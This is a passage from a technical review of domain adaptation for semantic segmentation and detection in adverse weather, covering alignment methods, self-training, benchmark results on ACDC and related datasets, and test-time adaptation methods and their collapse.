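This β is a tolerance, unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Perfect features for the suburban road would have ratios of 0.25 for pedestrians and 1.19 for everything else, so β = 0.19 is enough. If the share of pedestrians instead rose from 5% to 20%, the largest ratio would be 4 and β would have to be at least 3. The KL penalty is stricter, since for the suburban road it would be 0.094 nats even with perfect features.

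A larger β weakens the guarantee. Examples that the classifier gets wrong in the source may be up to 1 + β times as common in the target, which can add β times the source error to the target error. With β = 3 and a source error of 2%, that is up to 6 percentage points. The right β also depends on the target proportions, which are unknown.

Relaxed alignment can still map a target class to the wrong source class. Wu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that similar inputs get similar features, that different classes are well separated, and that the examples of each class form a connected group across the two domains. Unlabelled images of every density of haze might connect clear air to thick fog. If the target images show only thick fog, a gap separates the domains and the last assumption is hard to defend.

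**Support alignment** ignores densities and requires only that each domain's features lie where the other domain also has some. Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, measure the mismatch as the average distance from a source feature to the nearest point the target can produce, plus the same average from target to source. They show that support alignment is the limit of relaxed alignment in both directions as the tolerances grow without bound.

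"Adversarial Support Alignment" (ASA) makes the distances easier to compute by replacing each feature with the single number that a domain classifier outputs for it. The paper proves that this preserves the comparison if the domain classifier is ideal and the densities have upper and lower limits. The critic used for the Wasserstein distance does not always preserve it.

A small batch can miss a rare class. When 5% of target regions are pedestrians, about one in five batches of 32 contains none, and aligning supports on such a batch would pull the source pedestrians towards the background. Tong and colleagues found that training on separate batches came closer to matching the full distributions than to matching only their supports. They therefore store the domain classifier's last 1,000 outputs for each domain and search these, as well as the current batch, for nearest neighbours.

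Support alignment assumes that every source class also occurs in the target. If the target had no pedestrians, the method would still push the source pedestrians towards other target classes. It also doesn't prevent reversed labels, since swapping two classes leaves the supports unchanged.

### RLSbench

The papers that propose these repairs use different datasets, ways of changing the class proportions and rules for choosing a model, so their results are hard to compare. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) compares 13 adaptation methods on the same tests. Five are adversarial alignment methods, including DANN, CDAN and their weighted versions. Four use self-training, in which a model learns from its own pseudo-labels, and four adjust a trained source model.

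The benchmark has 14 datasets of images, text and tables, which provide 56 pairs of source and target domains. The domains in each pair differ in appearance in fairly natural ways, as do photographs and drawings of the same objects or tissue samples from different hospitals. Garg and colleagues kept the source class proportions fixed and resampled the target to change its proportions. They used four levels of severity plus the original proportions, with two random draws at each, which makes 560 source–target pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models and chose settings and stopping points using only source data.

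The methods often beat source-only training when the class proportions changed little or not at all, but typically did worse than it under the most severe change. The exception was Noisy Student, a self-training method, on images. The problem therefore extended far beyond adversarial alignment, although the theory above concerns matched features. The weighted versions of DANN and CDAN improved on the originals but still often did worse than source-only training, as did SENTRY, a self-training method designed for changed class proportions.

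Garg and colleagues then added two known corrections to each method:

- At the start of each pass through the data, resample the source so that its classes are equally common, and resample the target in the same way using the model's predicted classes.
- After training, estimate the target class proportions and correct the model's outputs with the label-shift formula.

The first correction lets the method adapt to the change in appearance without also matching different class proportions. The second restores the target's proportions. Together, they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions changed a lot, but made a difference of less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same.

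No method was best in every setting. With the corrections, FixMatch, a self-training method, did best on images, and CDAN did best on tabular data. On text, no method beat source-only training with corrected outputs. Under the most severe change on images, recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics and applying the corrections often beat every more elaborate method.

Part of the gap between these results and the earlier, more favourable ones may come from how researchers choose the final model. When Garg and colleagues used target accuracy to decide when to stop training, scores rose by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had done this throughout.

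Both corrections are also weaker in fog because they rely on predicted classes. In the fog example, the estimated share of pedestrians was half the true share. RLSbench includes no street scenes, which would be harder to balance because one image contains many classes and the engineer cannot add cyclists without adding road and sky too.

### Newer tests

*CASUAL* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2023) follows RLSbench's procedure for changing class proportions and adds relaxed and support alignment, which RLSbench left out. (This is not the group behind the KL method.) Its method, also called CASUAL, aligns the supports of features combined with predicted classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the classes, for transfer from postal to handwritten digits and for VisDA. "Same" means the original class proportions and "severe" means the largest change. DANN and CDAN include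 both RLSbench corrections.

| Method | Digits, same | Digits, severe | VisDA, same | VisDA, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 73.9 | 73.8 | 55.6 | 55.1 |
| DANN, corrected | 96.2 | 72.3 | 75.5 | 56.4 |
| CDAN, corrected | 96.6 | 70.7 | 75.0 | 56.3 |
| Weighted DANN | 97.5 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 59.7 |
| Relaxed alignment | 87.4 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 62.5 |
| Support alignment (ASA) | 94.1 | 84.7 | 66.4 | 60.1 |
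| CASUAL | 98.0 | 88.3 | 74.3 | 63.2 |

Relaxed and support alignment lost much less accuracy than the other methods as the class proportions changed. When the proportions stayed the same, however, relaxed alignment was 9 points behind DANN on digits, and support alignment was 9 points behind DANN on VisDA. An engineer who expects similar class proportions in both domains may therefore still prefer to match the feature distributions more closely.

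Even with RLSbench's corrections, DANN and CDAN scored below source-only training on digits under the severe change. The choice of score may explain some of this. As on the suburban road, correcting the outputs can raise overall accuracy, the measure used in RLSbench, while lowering the average over classes. CASUAL's lead comes partly from two losses it adds to alignment, one that rewards confident predictions on target images and one that keeps predictions stable under small changes to the input. Without them it scored 84.9% on digits under the severe change, about the same as ASA.

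Counting people in photographs is a more direct test, because the proportion of crowded areas is part of what the model must predict. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares plain matching with matching only within levels of crowd density, such as background, sparse crowd and dense crowd. For the target images, the model's own predictions determine the levels. The table shows the average error in the number of people per image for transfers between the two parts of the ShanghaiTech collection.

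| Training | Part A to part B | Part B to part A |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.6 | 169.4 |
| Plain matching | 43.5 | 130.7 |
| Matching within density levels | 26.5 | 151.6 |
| The same, with a consistency loss | 17.8 | 108.8 |
| Training on target labels | 5.8 | 86.8 |

Plain feature matching reduced the error in one direction of adaptation and raised it by more than a third in the other. Matching within density levels gave lower error than no adaptation in both directions. To improve on plain matching in both directions as well, it needed an extra loss that makes the predictions for each level add up to the prediction for the whole image.

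Liang and colleagues also tested transfer between weather conditions. When trained on fog and haze and tested on snow, their model had an error of 91 people per image, compared with 216 for an earlier method. In the opposite direction, its error was 37, compared with 31 for the earlier method. This variant of their method uses no target images, so these results do not show whether matching foggy features to snowy ones would help.

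## Self-training on unlabelled bad-weather images

In self-training, a model predicts a label for every pixel of the target images, then continues training on these pseudo-labels together with the true source labels. This lets the model's estimate of p(y|x) change on target images. Marginal alignment, by contrast, compares p(z) between the domains, so it does not indicate which label a foggy or snow-covered region should have.

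Training a model on its own predictions does not always improve it. If the pedestrian detector receives only the binary cue and trains on its own top predictions in fog, it learns to output a pedestrian probability of 1 when the cue fires and 0 when it does not. Its error rate stays at 18%, and its probabilities move further from the true values of 0.56 and 0.12. Pseudo-labels help only when the target images contain structure that the first model did not fully use. Street scenes have plenty of such structure. For example, pavements run along roads, and hazy cars resemble clear ones.

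Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, call self-training the dominant approach for street scenes, because alignment alone is often not enough when appearance changes a lot. In their comparison on the transfer from Cityscapes to ACDC, AdaptSegNet, an adversarial alignment method from 2018, scored 33.4% mIoU, below the 38.0% of source-only DeepLabv2. But CRST, an early self-training method, scored only 32.8%, so pseudo-labels alone were not enough either. The large gains came later, with better networks and ways of limiting the damage from wrong labels.

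In object detection, *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that pseudo-labels alone worked better than either feature alignment alone or the two combined. Its tests included artificial fog and ACDC.

### One training step

Most current methods train two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, describe the usual scheme, and Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give typical settings. With one labelled source image and one unlabelled target image, a step works as follows:

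1. The student labels the source image. Its cross-entropy against the true labels is L_S.
2. The teacher labels every pixel of the unaltered target image. The most probable class at each pixel becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program calculates q, the share of target pixels whose top probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.968.
4. It cuts out the pixels of about half the classes in the source image and pastes them, with their true labels, onto the target image. The student labels this mixed image, which gives the loss L_T.
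5. It hides 70% of the patches in the target image. The student has to predict the teacher's labels for the whole image, including the hidden parts, which gives the loss L_M.
6. A gradient step updates the student. Each teacher weight then becomes 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the student's.

The combined loss is

L = L_S + q·λ_T·L_T + q·λ_M·L_M + λ_F·L_F

The λ values weight the terms. L_F penalises the distance between the student's features and those of a frozen pretrained encoder, which discourages the student from forgetting its pretraining. Not every method uses all four terms. Englert, Piva and colleagues dropped L_F because combining it with masking lowered the score.

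The slow average makes the pseudo-labels more stable. After 1,000 steps, the teacher's starting weights still make up 37% of its current weights, so a few bad batches cannot change the labels much. The pasted source pixels supply some labels that are certainly right within a foggy or snowy scene. Masking teaches the student to use context. For example, a hidden patch between a kerb and a house wall is probably pavement, even if snow has changed its texture.

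The confidence weight q is crude because it applies to the whole target image. If 60% of the pixels pass the threshold, every pseudo-label in the image gets a weight of 0.6, including the teacher's uncertain predictions for distant objects in fog. In the mixed image, Li and colleagues give the pasted source pixels full weight and apply q only to the target pixels. Confident mistakes also raise q, so the weight is useful only to the extent that the teacher's confidence reflects its accuracy.

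Continual updating improves on a simpler procedure that labels all the target images once with the source model and then trains a new model on them. Englert and colleagues tested both on a transfer from GTA5, a set of video-game images, to Cityscapes. Source-only training scored 71.8%, the simpler procedure 73.6% and the full scheme 79.8%.

### How errors reinforce themselves

Suppose the student cannot distinguish between the pixels in a group of snow-covered pavement pixels, and the teacher labels 30% of them as road and 70% as pavement. The student minimises its loss by giving every pixel in the group a 70% probability of being pavement. Its top prediction is then correct for all of them, so the error rate falls from the teacher's 30% to zero.

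If the teacher instead labels 60% of the pixels as road, the same process raises the error rate from 60% to 100%. The teacher is then updated with the student's weights, so its next labels are more consistently wrong. Its confidence also rises, which increases q and gives the wrong labels more influence. Correct source labels for clear pavements do not fix this, because a network can learn to label bare paving as pavement and smooth white ground as road.

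Li and colleagues note that many adaptation methods, including the strong 2023 method MIC, fail to segment snow-covered pavement. They also describe confusion between sky and road in fog and snow. The average score can rise despite such errors. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects results for DeepLabv2 in which the adaptation methods Refign and VBLC raised mIoU on ACDC from 38.0% to about 48%. But they lowered the IoU for road from 71.9% to about 50%, and for sky from 44.2% to just under 40%.

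Masking and similar methods reward predictions that stay the same when the image changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ultra* that a prediction can be stable and still wrong. If the student has learned that the ground in front of a car is always road, it will predict road under the snow without visual evidence. Restoring the image first can worsen the problem, because a restoration network may invent plausible texture that the segmentation network then labels with confidence. Their method lets restoration and segmentation influence each other only when a simulated training step suggests that doing so helps. In their ablation, the parts that control this exchange raised mIoU by only 0.6 points.

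Rare classes are at particular risk because if the teacher seldom predicts bicycles in heavy snow, the student trains on few examples of them, and the next teacher predicts even fewer. Many methods therefore sample source images that contain rare classes more often. Wang, Chen and colleagues train a separate network to choose which classes to paste into the mixed images, and reward it for balanced progress across classes. This raised mIoU on the ACDC validation images from 71.1% to 72.7%.

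### What the first model must get right

As the pavement example shows, self-training helps only if the first model predicts the right class more often than any other class within each group of pixels that the student treats alike. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. A model that labels 95% of an image correctly can still mislabel most of the snow-covered pavement, and self-training will then make that part worse.

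A second example shows how far the target can be from the source. Suppose a detector measures edge strength in each region. In clear air, the strength is spread evenly between 0 and 4 in background regions and between 6 and 10 in pedestrian regions, which make up 20% of the total. The detector reports a pedestrian when the strength is above 5. Fog multiplies every strength by the transmission t. The detector labels the foggy regions, then moves its threshold to the midpoint between the average strengths of the two labelled groups.

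At t = 0.7, pedestrians range from 4.2 to 7, so the old threshold misses 29% of them. The two labelled groups average 6.0 and 1.6, so the new threshold is the midpoint, 3.8. Background regions reach at most 2.8, so after one round of self-training the detector classifies every region correctly, although nobody supplied a target label.

At t = 0.34, about the transmission at 50 m in the dense fog described earlier, the values for pedestrians range from 2.0 to 3.4. None exceeds 5, so the detector labels every region as background. Training on those labels cannot teach it what a pedestrian looks like.

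**Gradual adaptation** avoids this failure by adapting the detector to intermediate conditions first. At t = 0.7, a second round of labelling moves the threshold to 3.5, where it stays. If the detector then repeats both rounds at t = 0.49 and again at t = 0.34, it misses about 30% of pedestrians at the start of each stage but detects them all by the end. Unlabelled images of light and moderate fog are enough. The method relies on the same kind of connection between clear air and thick fog that Wu, Kaushik and colleagues assumed for relaxed alignment.

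The example is favourable because a gap separates the two classes at every stage. For distant pedestrians in noisy images, the classes overlap, so each stage makes some errors and the next starts from a worse model. Large steps risk losing a class altogether, but smaller steps require more stages, over which errors can accumulate.

Results on Foggy Zurich, a set of real foggy street images, are consistent with the idea. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) lists 34.6% mIoU for an unadapted RefineNet and 46.8% for a curriculum method that moves from light fog to dense fog. Two adversarial methods scored 25.0% and 39.7%. These methods do not all use the same network, so the order of the stages may explain only part of the difference. Leta and colleagues reached 53.5% without any real foggy images, by training on artificial fog paired with the clear originals. Training on good artificial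 fog can therefore be a strong alternative to adaptation, at least in foggy conditions.

CoDA (2024) adapts to easier images before harder ones. It scored 72.6% on ACDC, compared with 68.0% for HRDA, the method it builds on. CoDA also adds components that respond to the severity of the conditions, so the gain may not come from gradual adaptation alone.

### From clear Cityscapes images to ACDC

The table shows mIoU on the ACDC test images. The adapted models were trained on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are large vision models trained on unlabelled web-scale image collections.

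| Method | Year | Encoder | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2, source-only | – | convolutional | 38.0 |
| DACS | 2021 | convolutional | 41.2 |
| DAFormer | 2022 | transformer | 55.4 |
| HRDA | 2022 | transformer | 68.0 |
| MIC | 2023 | transformer | 70.4 |
| CoDA | 2024 | transformer | 72.6 |
| Rein-A | 2025 | DINOv2, large | 77.7 |
| Rein-A | 2025 | DINOv2, giant | 78.4 |
| HeuSCM (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | 2026 | transformer | 72.9 |
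| Ultra (Wang, Li and colleagues) | 2026 | transformer | 73.0 |
| ICM (Li and colleagues) | 2026 | DINOv3 | 75.7 |

DACS introduced the mixing of source and target images. DAFormer combined this mixing with a transformer network, rare-class sampling and the penalty on forgotten features. HRDA combined a large low-resolution crop for context with a small high-resolution crop for detail, which raised the score by almost 13 points. IoU rose from 58.4% to 88.3% for road and from 51.3% to 85.9% for sky, so a large part of the gain came from big regions that DAFormer had confused. MIC then added masking.

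The 2026 methods that kept the same type of transformer improved on CoDA by less than half a point. Refign had already reached 72.1% in 2023 by using ACDC's clear images of the same places to correct its pseudo-labels. A vehicle entering an unfamiliar foggy street may not have a clear image of that street.

ICM, published in September 2026, targets confusion between large background classes such as road, pavement and sky. It divides each image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. For each of eight background classes, it ranks the patches by the gap between the teacher's two highest probabilities, then copies pixels from the more certain half over pixels with the same label in the less certain half. It trains the student to predict the original labels on the altered image. A doubtful patch of road now looks like a clearer one, so its label is more likely to match its pixels.

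On the ACDC validation images, this raised a DAFormer model from 62.6% to 64.5%, averaged over three runs. Mixing pixels between different classes lowered the score to 60.5%, and mixing within classes without regard to confidence gave 63.9%. The method still depends on the accuracy of the teacher's labels. If the teacher confidently labels snow-covered pavement as road, the method can copy that patch over real road and spread the error.

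Most of ICM's lead over MIC (75.7% against 70.4%) comes from the encoder. When Li and colleagues put DINOv3 into MIC as well, ICM added between 1.3 and 2.0 points to this stronger version, so the other 3 to 4 points come mainly from the change of encoder. Li and colleagues also used labelled ACDC validation images to choose settings.

Li and colleagues describe 75.7% as a new best result, but their comparison leaves out Rein-A, for which *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had already reported 77.7% and 78.4%. Rein-A freezes DINOv2 and trains the segmentation decoder and a small set of added parameters on pseudo-labels. It also uses outlines from the Segment Anything Model, a network that finds the boundaries of objects without naming them.

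Night images remain difficult. Li and colleagues suspect that ICM helps less in severe darkness, where sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart, and they attribute most of its gain to fog and snow. On Dark Zurich, a separate set of night images, DAFormer scored 53.8%, HRDA 55.9%, MIC 60.2% and Rein-A 71.5%. The large improvement with Rein-A suggests that the images contained much of the information needed, but the older networks failed to use it.

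The gap between adaptation and training with target labels has become hard to measure. Leta and colleagues list three models trained on ACDC labels: HRNet at 75.0%, Mask2Former at 77.3% and ViT-Adapter at 78.4%. The best adapted model matches ViT-Adapter but uses a different encoder, DINOv2, and might score higher if it were trained on ACDC labels. DeepLabv2 allows a more direct comparison, with 58.7% after adaptation with HeuSCM and 55.3% after training on ACDC labels. Adaptation scored higher probably because HeuSCM also used the Cityscapes labels, a newer training recipe and a Refign baseline.

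### Large pretrained models with and without adaptation

Adaptation may no longer be necessary if a better encoder accounts for so much of the progress. The closest test in bad weather is by Wei and colleagues, who trained a model called Rein-G on labelled Cityscapes images alone, adding about 1% as many parameters as the pretrained encoder contains. Rein-G scored 77.6% on the ACDC test images, with 76.4% in fog, 70.6% at night, 78.2% in rain and 79.5% in snow. The older HRNet, trained on ACDC labels, scored lower in every condition, by 5.3 points at night and 0.5 points in rain.

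Rein-A scores 77.7% to 78.4%, at most 0.8 points higher than Rein-G. The two results come from separate experiments with different training set-ups, so the true gain from adaptation could be larger or smaller. Validation scores suggest a gain of 5 points, from 71.9% to 76.9%, but Wei and colleagues report the same 76.9% for a transfer from GTA5 to Cityscapes, so the table that gives it for ACDC may be mislabelled.

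Rein-G was trained without ACDC images, but the millions of images used to pretrain its encoder probably included fog, snow and darkness. Its success therefore shows that broad pretraining can replace adaptation for fairly common weather. It is weaker evidence about conditions that are rare on the web, such as dense fog filmed through a dirty windscreen.

Englert and colleagues examined the question more systematically, using one DINOv2 model and the same adaptation method throughout. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes, their target dataset, for different labelled source sets. GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn and SynScapes contain computer-generated street images, while BDD, Vistas and ACDC contain real ones.

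| Labelled source data | Source-only | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 1.8 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | 4.9 |
| BDD | 77.7 | 80.3 | 2.6 |
| BDD, Vistas, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

A model trained on all the Cityscapes labels scored about 85%. Richer source data brought source-only training close to that level, so adaptation added little. With the richest real data, adaptation changed the score by −0.3 points, which may be noise. Englert and colleagues conclude that adaptation is not key to autonomous driving, because fine-tuning on varied source data is simpler and achieves nearly the same result.

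That conclusion does not carry over directly to bad weather, because the experiment moved from varied conditions to easy ones. The richest real source set included labelled ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and night, while the target, Cityscapes, contains images of clear days. An engineer who has only clear images and needs a model for fog faces the opposite problem. Englert and colleagues argue that varied source data are realistic in industry, which is plausible for ordinary roads but less so for a new sensor or an unusual climate.

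Their tests on WildDash2, a set of varied and difficult street scenes that no model had trained on, are more favourable to adaptation. For all five source sets, the adapted model scored 0.8 to 3.5 points higher than the source-only model. Adapting to clear Cityscapes streets had not reduced the model's performance in other conditions.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) compared adaptation with ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv3 outside driving. Adaptation helped substantially on satellite images, hurt on wildlife-camera photographs and made little difference on most of the medical and cell images. In object detection, *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, a large pretrained detector that can find objects named in text. The paper's method combines Grounding DINO with a detector trained on the source and adapts to unlabelled target images. It did consistently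 better than Grounding DINO alone with the same encoder, though part of that gain may come from the source labels.

Model size also affects how much adaptation helps. In 2024, Englert, Piva and colleagues adapted models from Cityscapes to Vistas, which covers many more places and conditions. With a large DINOv2 encoder, adaptation improved only slightly on source-only training.

Combining a few target labels with self-training can work better than using either alone. Englert and colleagues trained models on synthetic data, then added 186 labelled Cityscapes images, one sixteenth of the training set. Fine-tuning the source-only model on these images reached 83.0%. Self-training that also used the remaining images without labels reached 85.1%, the same as training on every Cityscapes label.

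The results support adaptation most strongly as protection against a poor choice of source data. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the source-only score by 3.8 points, from 79.7% to 75.9%, but lowered the adapted score by only 0.7, from 81.5% to 80.8%. With a wider range of unlabelled target images, including ACDC, the adapted model trained on SynScapes reached 82.2%. Both source sets looked like reasonable collections of synthetic streets, and without labelled target images an engineer would have struggled to tell which would transfer badly.

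## Adapting a model while it is in use

The self-training methods in the last section had labelled source images, a stock of unlabelled target images and plenty of computing time. A vehicle that drives into unexpected snow has only a trained model and a stream of unlabelled images. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual constraints. The source data are unavailable, often for reasons of privacy or storage. The model sees each batch of inputs once, has to predict immediately, and gets at most one training step per batch. It also gets no signal that the weather has changed. Even a one-second delay matters, because a car at 60 mph travels nearly 30 metres in that time.

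### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The smallest update leaves every trained weight alone. It changes only the mean and variance that batch normalisation stored during training, which no longer fit the features once fog has faded the image. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the stored source statistics (μ_s, σ_s²) with statistics from n recent inputs (μ_t, σ_t²):

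μ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

σ² = N/(N + n) · σ_s² + n/(N + n) · σ_t²

The source statistics count as much as N recent inputs. With N = 0, the model uses only the statistics of the recent inputs, and with a very large N, it uses almost only the source statistics. Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128 when n, the number of recent inputs, is below 32.

In the earlier example, fog lowered the share of positions where a unit activates from 16% to 0.3%. With N = 16, blending in 16 foggy images raises that share to 2%, and blending in 128 raises it to 10%.

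Schneider and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs each altered by one of 15 artificial corruptions, such as fog, snow or noise. A ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs classified 39.2% of the images correctly. Using statistics from batches of eight images raised this to 48.6%, and using statistics from all the images with the same corruption raised it to 50.7%.

### Minimising entropy

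Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*, also trains a few of the weights. After normalising a feature x, a batch-normalisation layer multiplies it by a scale γ and adds a shift β:

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Tent takes μ and σ from the current batch, then adjusts γ and β in every such layer to reduce the average entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

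Here p_c is the predicted probability of class c. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Each step comes after the prediction for the current batch, so it helps only with later batches.

Low entropy means high confidence, and Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that confident predictions were more often right, even on corrupted images. But the loss doesn't use the true labels, so Tent can reinforce wrong predictions, as self-training can. On ImageNet-C, Tent reached 56.0% accuracy, compared with 50.1% from recomputing statistics alone. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, it lowered accuracy from 28.7% to 20.2%.

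### Updating all the weights

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoTTA, which trains all of the model's weights using a student and a teacher, as in offline self-training. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the current image. If the original source model has low confidence on that image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies to get a more stable label.

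CoTTA also resets a few randomly chosen weights to their source values after each step:

W ← M·W₀ + (1 − M)·W

For each weight, M is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.01, the value used in the experiments on small photographs, a weight returns to its source value once every 100 steps on average.

Wang, Fink and colleagues tested CoTTA on street scenes with a SegFormer transformer trained on Cityscapes. The model received 400 ACDC images each of fog, night, rain and snow, in that order, and went through the sequence ten times. The table shows mIoU in per cent, with both first-round and tenth-round scores where the score changed.

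| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 69.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| Recomputed statistics | 62.3 | 38.0 | 54.6 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| Tent | 69.0 → 61.8 | 40.2 → 29.8 | 60.1 → 51.9 | 57.3 → 47.8 | 52.3 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 → 70.8 | 41.2 → 41.0 | 62.4 → 62.8 | 59.7 | 58.6 |

CoTTA's modest gain of 1.9 points lasts through all ten rounds. Tent starts level with the unadapted model but ends about 9 points behind it.

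The architecture explains part of these results. Transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which has no stored statistics to replace. SegFormer has a single batch-normalisation layer, and recomputing its statistics made results worse overall. Tent can still train the scales and shifts of the other layers, but it loses the benefit of corrected statistics.

CoTTA's flexibility requires more time and memory, since it has to hold two networks. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, timed it on 10,000 small images. The unadapted model took 3.4 seconds and CoTTA took 40.7, even though they had cut the number of altered copies of each image from 32 to 1. The problem is worse with large pretrained models, and *TestMate* (2026) warns that models the size of CLIP or Segment Anything may be too slow for adaptation on the road.

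### Consecutive frames resemble one another

All these updates rely on recent inputs being a fair sample of current conditions, which they often aren't when a camera films the same street for many frames in a row. At 30 frames per second, 64 frames cover about two seconds. If a channel's average response has a correlation of 0.9 between any two of those frames, the mean over all 64 is about as noisy as the mean of 1.1 independent images. With N = 16, the blending formula gives the new statistics a weight of 80%, but 1.1 independent images would get only about 6%. The statistics then reflect the walls and trees of one street as well as the weather, and the model subtracts the effects of both.

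*NOTE* (2022) explains the damage similarly. Averaging over a batch should cancel out the peculiarities of single images, but it can't when all the images share them. Its remedy keeps the source statistics as a base and corrects them separately for each image, so it doesn't need a varied batch. However, *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) found the corrected layers very sensitive to their settings, which an engineer can't tune without target labels.

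RoTTA, the method in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023), keeps a running average of the normalization statistics, starting from the source values. A slow average includes frames from many streets but reacts late. If each new frame has a weight of 0.001, the average needs 693 frames, or 23 seconds at 30 frames per second, to move halfway to a new value. That is fast enough when fog gathers but far too slow when a car leaves a tunnel.

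Small batches cause a related problem. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) measured errors on small photographs whose corruption changed gradually. The unadapted model got 25% wrong. CoTTA got 11% wrong with batches of 200 images, 17% with 64 and 59% with 16. With one image at a time, its error was 90%, no better than guessing among the ten classes. Small batches do less harm with street images, because each image supplies many features, though all from one scene.

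### A change in class proportions looks like a change in appearance

Suppose a channel outputs 1 in regions that contain a pedestrian and 0 elsewhere. In the source data, 20% of regions contain a pedestrian, so the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. After normalisation, regions with a pedestrian score 2 and the rest score −0.5. A later unit detects a pedestrian when the score is above 1.

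Now the vehicle stops at a crossing where a crowd fills 80% of regions. The recomputed mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is again 0.4, so a pedestrian scores only 0.5. The detector misses everyone in the crowd, although pedestrians look the same as before. It would have found them all with the stored statistics.

*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that recomputing normalization statistics can fail catastrophically when class proportions change. Later layers are the most sensitive because their channels often respond to particular classes. The proposed method therefore adapts only selected channels, but the others keep source statistics that may be wrong for the new data.

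Another remedy, used by NOTE and RoTTA, is to store recent images in a memory with roughly equal numbers from each predicted class and adapt the model to that memory. This requires extra storage and depends on the model's predictions, which are least reliable in bad weather. If the model labels foggy pedestrians as background, they enter the memory as background. "Label Shift Adapter" trains an extra component that adjusts the model to the current class proportions, which requires another training stage before deployment. One can also correct the model's outputs using estimated class proportions, but fog distorts those estimates.

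### Collapse

Tent's loss has a more basic flaw. A model that labels every pixel as road with complete certainty has zero entropy, the lowest possible value. If road covers 40% of the image, this model is wrong about the other 60%, yet its loss is as low as a perfect model's. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues recognised that this can happen when entropy is minimised on a single prediction, and relied on parameters shared across a whole batch to prevent it. Sharing makes this solution harder to reach, but a large enough shift β in a late layer can still make the model favour one class everywhere.

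One remedy adds a reward for using all classes equally often. This reward suits street scenes poorly, because equal use of 19 classes would give bicycles and road about 5% of the pixels each. EATA, a method from 2022, instead skips uncertain predictions and those that resemble the average of earlier ones, and it penalises movement away from the source weights. The penalty slows adaptation, and computing it requires some source data.

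Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, showed how much the length of a test matters. The usual benchmark joined the corruptions of ImageNet-C into a stream of 750,000 images. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), has streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually changes into another, such as fog into rain. They say a model has "collapsed" if it ends up less accurate than the unadapted one. The table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50, in per cent, at three levels of difficulty. ETA is EATA without its penalty.

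| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

A model that recomputes its statistics for each batch never collapses here, because it carries no errors forward. CoTTA collapses despite its averaged teacher and random resets. ETA had looked stable on the shorter benchmark, where its result was 43.8%.

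RDumb is ETA with all the source weights restored every 1,000 steps. It works because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. On unchanging corruptions, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, while 1,000 steps cover 64,000. However, the model must adapt again after each reset, possibly during a snowstorm. At 30 frames per second, 12,500 images would take about seven minutes. The exact interval matters little, at least on the corruptions that Press and colleagues used to choose it, where accuracy was 46.0% with resets every 500 steps and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

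A reset triggered by early signs of collapse would be more efficient, but those signs are hard to find. Press and colleagues saw the weights grow steadily under entropy minimisation, but the large growth came only after accuracy had collapsed.

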